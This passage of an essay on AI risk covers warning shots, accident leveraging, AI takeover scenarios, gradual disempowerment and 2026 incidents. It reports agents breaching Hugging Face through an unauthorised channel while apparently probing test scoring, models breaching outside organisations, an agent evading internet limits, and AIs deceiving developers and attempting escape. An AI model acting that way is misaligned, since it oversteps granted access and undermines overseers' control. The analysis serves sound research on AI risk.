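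The smaller figure depends on whether a delay also postpones humanity's end. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that the value of reaching each stage of history sooner depends on whether the end would also come sooner. If the end date is fixed, for example by the brightening sun, humanity loses its final 50 years, which might be much better than the average. If humanity will instead die out soon after inventing a terrible weapon, a delay postpones the weapon too, and humanity might lose nothing. But even if the final years were a thousand times as valuable as the average, the extra risk would still be 200 times as bad as the delay.

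The length of the future matters much more. With a hazard of 0.1% per century, humanity can expect to last about 100,000 years, so one percentage point amounts to 1,000 years, only 20 times the direct loss of 50 years. With Thorstad's example of a 20% risk per century, the expected future is about 500 years, so one percentage point amounts to five years, a tenth of the direct loss. The two losses are equal when the expected future is 5,000 years. So the indirect effects of a disaster far outweigh the direct ones only for someone who thinks that a good future has a real chance of lasting.

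Nobody can measure a change of one percentage point in the risk of existential catastrophe, and Tarsney takes seriously the objection that such distant effects may be nearly impossible to predict. The objection makes any estimate doubtful, but it doesn't justify ignoring the indirect effects. In the billion-year example, a rise in risk of more than 5 in 100 million is worse than losing 50 years. A fall of that size would make the disaster good for the long-run future, however many people it killed. Ord's framework measures only value, and he says it doesn't cover other parts of morality, so someone could accept the arithmetic and still think it wrong to let a disaster happen.

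### Effects in both directions

Most of the likely responses to an AI disaster could make later catastrophes either less or more likely.

| What follows the disaster | How it could make the future safer | How it could make the future more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safety rules | Developers test their systems properly and report failures | The rules address the last failure and create false confidence about the next one |
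| A pause in AI development | Researchers gain time to work on alignment | Companies release much stronger systems all at once when the pause ends |
| Emergency powers | Governments can shut down dangerous systems quickly | Leaders keep the powers and use AI to make their rule permanent |
| War, or fear of war | Rivals frightened by a near miss agree to limits | Countries race to build stronger AI weapons |
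| Lost trust | People stop giving AI control of armies and power grids | States blame each other and stop cooperating |
| Damaged industry and fewer people | Survivors build reserves and shelters | A second disaster hits a society that cannot cope with it |

The effects of a pause depend on how it ends. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, warn that a ban on using AI would probably not stop investors from paying for research. Companies would then have much more capable systems ready when the ban ended, and society would meet them all at once instead of gradually. A ban on the research itself would avoid this problem but would be harder to enforce. If fear of AI were strong enough, governments might also ban research on how to align it.

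Emergency powers could do the most lasting harm, because they might let someone settle the future. Forethought points out that people can change the long-run future by postponing or bringing forward irreversible decisions. A pause might postpone such decisions, whereas a frightened government might make them in a few weeks, for example by creating a permanent world authority to police AI. The authority might be necessary, but it would be hard to get its limits right in such fear and haste. Leaders might also use the danger as an excuse to protect their own power. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes powerful people banning advanced AI for this reason. Such a ban might save humanity from AI but also be a step towards a lasting dictatorship.

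A disaster caused by one country's AI could lead to war if another country mistook it for a deliberate attack. A damaged society would also be easier to defeat. If an AI failed to overthrow a world of eight billion people, a later one might succeed against two billion survivors with few working factories. Humanity may be able to recover from one such disaster, but repeated disasters without recovery in between are a different danger.

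These effects can easily cancel out. Suppose the chance of a later existential catastrophe was 10% before the disaster, and the disaster has a 30% chance of leading to rules that halve this risk, a 20% chance of starting an arms race that doubles it, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. The new risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 10.5%, slightly worse than before. If the chance of an arms race is only 10% and the chance of no change is 60%, the new risk is 9.5%, slightly better than before. People who disagree modestly about politics can therefore disagree about whether the disaster makes the future better or worse, and either shift is 100,000 times as large as the loss of 50 years.

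### Would there be a warning?

People interested in AI risk call an event a "warning shot" if it does limited harm and alerts the world to a greater danger. Some of them hope that a failed takeover or a serious accident will prompt governments to act before someone builds an AI system that cannot be stopped.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think this hope is mostly mistaken. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI able to kill everyone would not attack so clumsily that people could stop it at the last moment. Any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against plagues.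 If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that it had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would refuse.

Warnings can also arrive so gradually that nobody reacts. The damage an AI does is not proportional to its progress toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that by August 2025, AI systems had already deceived their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world had largely ignored this. They expect that by the time AIs become competent at escaping, people will be used to hearing about escape attempts.

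They also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes to damaged wiring, a leaking coolant pipe and the pure oxygen in the cabin. They understood every part of the spacecraft, and later missions succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

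The COVID-19 pandemic is Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence about how governments respond to disasters. Experts had warned before the pandemic about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started it. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares write that such research was continuing largely without restriction in August 2025. They concede that a shock can bring about a drastic policy if people who support it are ready. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

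#### The argument that flawed AI would strike too early

Some hostile AIs would make planning mistakes, and the least careful might act first. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems each secretly estimate how many years they need to prepare for a takeover, and that their estimates are normally distributed around the true answer of ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate, about three and a half years on average, would attack first. It would attack long before it was ready, and its failure would alert people to the others. With ten systems, the lowest estimate averages about seven years, and with three it is a little over eight.

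This argument depends on the systems making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably misjudge the task in similar ways, so they might behave more like one planner than a thousand. The argument also fails if AI improves very fast. If early systems needed a century to prepare, even an overconfident one would still be waiting when a newer system that needed only a year made its move. And if AI went from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, there would be no time for a failed attack.

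Even if a superintelligence would be cautious, there could still be warnings, because weaker systems will exist first and some may be reckless. But people could misread those systems' failures. A bungled attack, for example, might look ridiculous and reassure them.

#### Accidents as a route to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues are more hopeful about accidents. They ask how humanity could survive for thousands of years alongside AI that might destroy it, and one of their answers is a worldwide ban on making AI more powerful. A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether the danger is real, AI is very profitable, and any country that stops may fall behind one that does not. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also make it easier for countries to stop together, by giving every government the same obvious thing to prohibit at the same moment.

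To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large and clearly caused by AI, with no easy fix that made the technology seem safe again. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose a small accident has a 50% chance of happening and would then have a 2% chance of leading to a ban, so that it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a ban. A medium accident, with chances of 10% and 25%, adds 2.5 points. One that kills a tenth of humanity, with chances of 1% and 80%, adds 0.8 points. On these invented figures, medium accidents add the most to the chance of a ban.

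Safety work that prevents an accident also prevents any ban the accident might have led to. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that would destroy a small city if safety technology did not stop it. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident that does happen to build support for a ban. Their example assumes that people would ignore a narrow escape, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that a narrow escape could be enough to bring about a ban. If so, safety workers could prevent the harm and publicise how close it came, which would remove much of the conflict between preventing accidents and learning from them.

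In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if a serious AI failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI grows more powerful, then safety measures that delay the first failure do harm. They compare such measures to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall, which helps her climb higher and so makes the fall worse. They respond to the objection that safety will keep improving by arguing that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, while the possible damage may grow without limit.

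The argument is weakest in assuming that failure is certain. If the risk declines fast enough over time, there is a good chance that failure never happens, and safety work is one way to reduce the risk. The climbing analogy also assumes a single fall. A society that recovers from an early failure and builds better systems may avoid later ones, so the first failure is a poor measure of how badly things will turn out overall. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a version of this reply, in which a climber who breaks an ankle learns more than one who is only bruised. A later, more serious first failure would then be more useful, provided people survive it.

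#### The critics of accident leveraging

Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a nearly fatal one may come too late. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would give no warning.

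The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the moral problem that a regulator who deliberately left the rules weak, hoping for an accident, would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator who left the rules weak only to promote economic growth might avoid this charge, but would have no plan for turning an accident into a ban.

Vredenburgh also argues that people learn little from accidents about dangers that build up slowly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had been holding less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from the others, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system absorbed every shock until it became too fragile to absorb the next one. If AI spreads through armies, markets and governments in a similar way, a lack of serious accidents may be a poor guide to how close the system is to breaking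 down. She recommends testing systems for hidden weakness, as regulators have tested banks since the crisis, instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any sense that matters morally. They want people to put more effort into turning accidents that have already happened into effective policy. This answers the objection about using victims, but it no longer supports the original paper's more striking suggestion that there is a reason to do less safety work.

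Sterri and Skjelbred think that a different kind of shock, rapid job losses, could unite workers around the world behind a ban, and that companies could not dismiss the losses as a glitch. They admit that mass unemployment could also produce authoritarian governments, international tension, and more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against automation have usually only delayed it, as when the Luddites failed to keep machines out of English textile mills. They know of one small success, a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that angry workers in the United States have little influence on policy in China, and that the more widely people use AI, the harder it becomes to give up.

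### The incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 give some evidence about how companies and governments respond to AI failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after communicating through an unauthorised channel. Later in July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

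None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test scored them. Both companies' systems were doing tasks their developers had set, but went beyond what anyone had permitted. The incidents are evidence about how well people control AI agents, but only weak evidence about whether an AI would try to take over.

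#### How companies responded

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

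On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company then stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) connects the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. It also reports that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has added enough safeguards.

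OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Before that, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made the same promise, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

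#### How governments responded

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026). On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

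Other steps went further or were harder to connect to the incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked for such rules and that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, but the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). The United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the US government announced a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’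 Czar* (October 2026).

#### Learning from small failures

These responses count against the claim that nobody reacts to AI warnings. Companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work within weeks, although the incidents did far less harm than a plague or a war. Outside researchers also studied the agents' messages and drew a conclusion about what the agents had been trying to do. This was closer to an accident investigation than to simple retraining. It explained the agents' behaviour but did not identify the cause inside the model, whereas NASA could trace a failure to a damaged wire.

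The incidents also support the worry that people will treat a failure as fixable and carry on. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. *Path to Astra* classes the model as OpenAI's first with critical hacking abilities. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a version without its usual safeguards attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The unwanted behaviour was more common in the more capable model, but the test used a pre-release version, so it doesn't show that the later precautions failed.

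People can learn only from failures they notice. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches happened in April, and the public heard about them at the end of July. If an AI became better at hiding such actions, fewer incidents might be recorded while the danger grew. The Hugging Face attack is also some evidence against the argument that reckless systems will expose careful ones. Hundreds of agents that should have worked separately joined the same plan, so their mistakes were far from independent.

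Three months is too short to judge whether the lessons will last, and a serious disaster might produce a much stronger reaction. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that even accidents that changed a technology, such as the Hindenburg airship fire and the Chernobyl explosion, have not been shown to restrain one for a thousand years. A ban prompted by an AI disaster would have to last much longer than the effects of any of these accidents have, unless it only needed to hold until researchers found a reliable way to make powerful AI safe.

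## Whether muddling through can last

A world muddles through if it avoids catastrophe without reaching a lasting settlement, for example by defeating a few rogue AI systems, repairing the damage and continuing to argue about what to do next. If the AI transition settles the long-run future whichever way it goes, no such world can last, so a single way for one to last would refute the claim.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) divides long-run scenarios into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. A world is muddling through only while it could still end up much better or much worse, so recurrent collapse and plateau don't qualify. A civilisation that rises and falls within narrow limits for ever, or stops developing for good, has a future as settled as one under a permanent dictatorship.

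### What each kind needs

Governments could agree to keep AI below the level at which it could take over the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the United States' technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* explains that they have to act together because analysts in the scenario expect China to continue its research if the United States slows down alone.

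Both plans are temporary. A permanent ban would require every country able to build dangerous AI to keep supporting it through changes of government, and inspectors to keep catching cheats. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that safety research can be hard to tell from research on making AI more capable, and that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. Inspection would also get harder if dangerous AI took fewer chips to build. If a forbidden system needs 100,000 specialised chips today and the number halves every two years, it would need about 100 after twenty years, which would fit in a small room.

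People could instead use powerful AI that they only partly control, and catch most of its mistakes. This works as long as their ability to check the AI keeps up with what it can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this arrangement and finds it unstable. In its model, competition pushes firms towards a structure in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking, overstretched group of experts vouches for the results. The paper treats alignment as continual maintenance and suggests ways to slow this drift, including tools that turn an AI's complicated behaviour into signals experts can reliably read, and AI that helps train new experts once the junior jobs in which people used to learn have gone.

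Barak gives another reason to doubt that partial control of AI will stay partial. If AI systems help to build their successors, he finds it hard to believe that the amount of misalignment will stay exactly the same from one version to the next. If it grows by 10% per version, it will be about 117 times as large after fifty versions, and if it shrinks by 10% per version, only about 0.5% of it will remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, but he admits that treating misalignment as a single quantity is a simplification. Even if he is right, people with obedient AI systems could still disagree about everything else, so firm control over AI would not settle the future by itself.

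A third possibility is a balance among several powers, each with advanced AI and none able to conquer the rest. For the balance to last, no power can gain a decisive lead, and every power must believe that an attack would fail. A lead that looks temporary is especially dangerous, because whoever holds it has a reason to use it before it disappears. Barak imagines the United States and China developing AI in secret, in an atmosphere like that of the hydrogen bomb race, until one of them thinks it is briefly ahead and strikes. The balance could also end if the powers became so secure that they could divide up the galaxy for good, as Karnofsky suggests.

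Finally, the world could suffer one disaster after another and repair the damage each time, but it would have to finish each repair before the next disaster. Suppose disasters strike at random, once every 200 years on average, and each takes 50 years to repair. The chance that the next one strikes during the repairs is 1 − e^(−50/200), or about 22%, and the chance of getting through ten disasters without such an overlap is only about 8%. If disasters come once every 1,000 years on average instead, these chances are about 5% and 61%. An overlap need not be fatal, but a half-rebuilt society is much more vulnerable to another disaster.

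### Two hazards at once

In the single-hazard model, a good future lasted until a catastrophe ended it. An unsettled world could also suffer a lasting catastrophe, but it might instead reach a good settlement that lasts. Suppose the chance of a good settlement is 2% per century and the chance of a lasting catastrophe is 1%. The probability that the world is still unsettled after n centuries is then (1 − 0.02 − 0.01)ⁿ, or 0.97ⁿ, which is about 74% after 1,000 years and about 5% after 10,000. All such worlds eventually settle, and two-thirds of them settle well, because a good settlement is twice as likely as a catastrophe in every century.

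The result is very different if the chances change over time.

| What happens to the two chances | Unsettled after 1,000 years | Never settled | Settled well in the end | Catastrophe in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay the same | 74% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Both halve each century | 94% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Only the chance of catastrophe halves | 80% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Only the chance of a good settlement halves | 87% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

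In this table, muddling through lasts only if both chances fall quickly. If only the chance of catastrophe falls, the world still stays unsettled for a long time but nearly always ends well. The bottom row describes a world that becomes less able to reach lasting agreements but no safer, perhaps because rival powers veto every shared institution. After 1,000 years, 80% of the worlds that are becoming safer and 87% of those that are not would still be muddling through. People living in them might find it hard to tell which kind they were in.

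Karnofsky gives a reason to expect that every world will settle. On Cold Takes, he writes that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and that a few years under a society in favour of it could fix the future indefinitely. Digital people who thought much faster than humans would get those chances sooner. If a digital society lived a hundred times as fast as ours, and the 3% applied to each century its members experienced, the chance of settling within one calendar century would be 95%.

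As with a single hazard, though, more chances for a settlement make one certain only if the probability of each does not shrink too fast. An open society could last if its defenses improved quickly enough with each attempt to seize permanent power. If attempts continued and its defenses did not improve, one would almost certainly succeed eventually.

### Why it might break down

#### Competition after a gentle start

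*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a fairly optimistic scenario in which AI improves gradually, experiments on early systems teach people useful things about later ones, and defences catch any AI that tries to grow out of control. The AI systems are somewhat kind and set the Earth aside as a protected zone, but nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority runs the world. The author still guesses that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years of such a transition, and thinks 80 is very unrealistic. Some might instead become digital minds without clearly agreeing to it, or have to change themselves much faster than they would like.

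Like Hanson's forecast, the argument is about selection. Digital minds are easy to copy, and at least some of their lineages will want to expand as fast as they can. If one lineage in a million doubles every year while the others stay the same size, after twenty years it is as large as all the others together. While the solar system has unused resources, everyone can grow, and weaker groups may be safe. Once those resources run out, the fast growers can expand only by taking what others have, and a protected Earth would be a tempting target. Kindness in the first generation of AI systems would not help unless every later generation kept it.

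The author thinks preventing this would require something that permanently polices the most aggressive lineages and is wise enough to leave other kinds of change alone. A coalition of well-meaning AI systems could set this up, but it would have to act early. Minds that fast might go through hundreds or thousands of years of history during a one-year delay, and by then most of them might no longer care.

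One commenter thinks the argument does not need selection, because colonial empires treated weaker peoples terribly while ordinary humans were in charge. On this view, a few people with obedient AI could be enough to ruin everyone else. Another points out that if nobody could conquer a well-defended region, people who fell behind would lose the rest of the universe but would not have to die. Much therefore depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space, which MacAskill tentatively expects.

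The author is very uncertain, and concedes in the comments that a world could muddle through for a while and find good safeguards along the way. So the argument is only against muddling through permanently. It also depends on there being no authority that could stop a lineage from doubling, and twenty years is long enough for people or AI systems to notice a lineage that is doubling.

#### Losing influence without a takeover

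People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to another reason, which is that these systems need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms have to pay people to make things and persuade people to buy them.

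If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and so does people's power as customers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, whereas governments funded by oil revenue have often been less responsive. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits might resemble the oil states. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that relies on them cannot mistreat their families too badly, but replacing them with machines would remove both limits. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, unless AI systems can keep spreading it.

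Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If the state shares out the profits, everyone can afford to live, but citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them. Firms and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI lose ground to competitors that accept, so the result can come about without anyone intending it.

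Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while losing their influence. Suppose people initially control 95% of the economy, and the part they control grows by 3% a year while the part AI systems control grows by 30%. After thirty years, people are 2.4 times as rich but control less than 2% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

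This process would worry even people who think an AI takeover is unlikely. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, describes it as a threat even in worlds that would have survived the faster dangers, and its author knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the greater the reward for evading it. They make a stronger case for why people's influence would shrink than for what the long-run future would then contain, since an economy that no longer served people might still change direction many times.

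#### Everything going wrong together

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, expects the dangerous period to be short and confused. His *Catastrophe through Chaos*, written in early 2025, describes what he considers the typical way for the transition to go badly, though not the most likely outcome overall. In this scenario, developers learn to align AI well enough that it gives its owners an enormous advantage, but not well enough to trust a superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Moving from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, so people can still affect the outcome but are under great pressure.

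During that time several dangers grow at once: war between great powers, a terrorist attack or other misuse, a company or country seizing power, and AI that nobody controls. Everyone involved acts reasonably given their incentives and blames somebody else. If there were five such dangers, each with an independent 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 41%. Barak likewise thinks that if AI turns out badly, the most likely explanation is a "hot mess" of many causes. He compares it to the First World War, a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended. He still expects a good outcome overall.

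Hobbhahn assumed that failures would never seem serious enough to justify drastic action, and that companies were extremely unlikely to pause voluntarily. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count against the second assumption, although no company has yet held back for long while its competitors pulled ahead. In terms of the two hazards, his story implies a high chance of catastrophe for a few years, but gives no reason to think the chance would stay high for those who got through.

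#### No familiar world with transformative AI

Some people argue that a world with transformative AI could not plausibly stay familiar in other ways. They object to predictions in which AI solves a technical problem, such as growing cheap meat from cells, and a farm lobby then blocks the product just as it would today. An AI able to do the research could also do the work of lobbyists, lawyers and civil servants, so politics would change along with science.

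Even the slower future that the AI Futures Project recommends would be very strange. According to the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Unless AI progress stalls first, muddling through probably won't mean ordinary life with better software. But even a very strange world could still leave the long-run future open. The Industrial Revolution changed how nearly everyone lived, and it left later generations with more power over the future than their ancestors had.

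### Why it might hold

Slow adoption and continued rivalry would both help keep the future open, and a messy transition may also be safer than it looks. Karnofsky thinks humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on AI risk hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He calls this "success without dignity".

In his account, AI about as capable as a person might be easy to align, perhaps because it learns humanlike concepts from human writing and needs only a little further training to act on them. People could then run enough aligned systems to greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. The aligned systems could search the others for hidden dangers, repair security holes and help with alignment research. That research might have to keep pace with AI progress only until someone found a method that needed few resources and worked on stronger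 systems, or demonstrated the danger so clearly that governments agreed to monitor AI development. Each success would make the next one easier, so the chance of catastrophe would fall.

Karnofsky compares society's likely response to a bed net full of holes, which may still keep someone from catching malaria. He considers three objections: AI might quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, even human-level AI might develop ambitious goals of its own, and attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe. He gives each less than a 50% chance of being right, but together they could still make success unlikely. If each had an independent 40% chance, all three would be wrong only 22% of the time, though that is still above the 10% he defends. But his argument is about avoiding a takeover, and he thinks almost any outcome would be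 possible once aligned, human-level AI was widespread. If he is right, the world could survive the transition by muddling through, but its long-run future might still be settled soon afterwards.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known danger that people have lived with for decades without resolving it. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, although nine countries have them. This record rules out some pessimistic views but is weak evidence about the long run. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been about 8%. With a yearly risk of 1% it would have been 44%, and with 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, and at that rate the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is only 37%.

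The comparison with AI is also loose. Nuclear weapons cannot design better weapons or replace the soldiers who guard them, and making them requires materials that inspectors can track. Barak notes that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested weapons, and that the world accepted this as a worthwhile tradeoff. He thinks a similar bargain is harder for AI because the same technology has so many peaceful uses. Still, the history of nuclear weapons shows that a danger can stay unresolved for more than eighty years, through several crises and the collapse of one of the two superpowers.

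Public resistance might also keep people from gradually losing their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws, and technologies have often developed differently as a result. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. A trend towards human irrelevance could therefore slow down or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and would reply that the money and influence of AI companies will be working against it. Jedlička's objection is a fair criticism of smooth forecasts, but it is less reassuring, because resistance keeps the future open by making it less predictable, and the possible results include wars. He thinks the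 mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a violent break in social life, and Barak warns that swinging between rushing AI into use and banning it in panic could be dangerous.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay defends muddling through as a policy. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the commenter doubts that anyone can foresee where a new technology will lead. The commenter argues that someone in 1712 who tried to design a path from the steam engine to a permanently good future would have failed, and that any drastic step might have made things worse. Similarly, a centralised plan made today might lead to a tyranny nobody could escape. The commenter says this without claiming that muddling through will probably end well. This is a reason not to settle the future early, but it doesn't make the unsettled period last any longer.

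### An outcome or a delay

A treaty that postpones superintelligence is designed only to delay it. If people have partial control over AI that helps to build its successors, they will probably end up with either firm control or none. A world that keeps having to recover from disasters lasts only if disasters become rarer or recovery becomes faster. A balance of powers is the most likely arrangement to last, because it doesn't depend on anything that must run out, but it would need to survive every new weapon and every temporary lead. Nobody has described a mechanism that would keep the chances of both a good settlement and a catastrophe falling for thousands of years, so muddling through will probably only delay a lasting outcome.

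The delay could still be long. If worlds had a constant 3% chance of settling per century, more than half would still be unsettled 2,000 years after the transition. A delay that long would keep the coming decades from being decisive.

If the long-run future stayed unsettled for centuries, that alone would be poor evidence about whether the chance of settling it was constant or falling. Suppose someone thinks two possibilities equally likely: the chance is a constant 3% per century, or it starts at 3% and halves each century. After 1,000 unsettled years, they should put the probability that the chance is halving at only 56%. After 10,000 years, they should put it at 95%. Finding out sooner requires looking at what is causing the chance to rise or fall.

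One sign that muddling through is only a delay would be that people find it harder each year to take back the decisions they have handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation with no realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so the amount of work AI does is not enough to show whether they have lost that influence. A better test is to try taking some decisions back. A government could run its tax office without AI for a month, or a court could overrule an automated decision and see whether anyone obeys. Human influence has survived if such reversals keep working without becoming much more expensive, but it may already be disappearing if officials stop attempting them because the country could not cope.

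Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could show the trend earlier, such as the share of the economy that AI produces, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Increasingly complex new laws could be a sign that people no longer understand the rules they live under. None of these measures has a known threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open problem.

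The unsettled state would seem more likely to last if treaties survived changes of government and at least one serious crisis. Other evidence would be countries losing a lead in AI without a war, inspectors catching dangerous projects earlier each time, and misalignment shrinking as AI became more capable. The little evidence on misalignment, from the British government's simulated hacking tests, is discouraging, but it covers only two models. The same comparison across the next several generations of models would provide much stronger evidence.

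## How much uncertainty the transition removes, and what that means for acting now

If muddling through usually delays a lasting outcome, the AI transition could leave much of the future open for centuries. How much it settles overall depends on how likely each kind of outcome is and how uncertain the future would still be after each one. A single formula combines the two.

### The settled share as a formula

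Let V be the value of the long-run future and S the state of the world once the transition is over. The settled share is

1 − E[Var(V|S)] / Var(V).

Var(V) is today's long-run variance, the average squared distance between V and its expected value given what people know now. Var(V|S) is the variance that would remain for an observer who knew S. Nobody yet knows which S will come about, so E[…] averages the remaining variance over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The fraction is the share of today's variance that the transition leaves open, and subtracting it from one gives the share it removes. The result is zero if knowing S would give the observer no information about V, and one if S would determine V completely.

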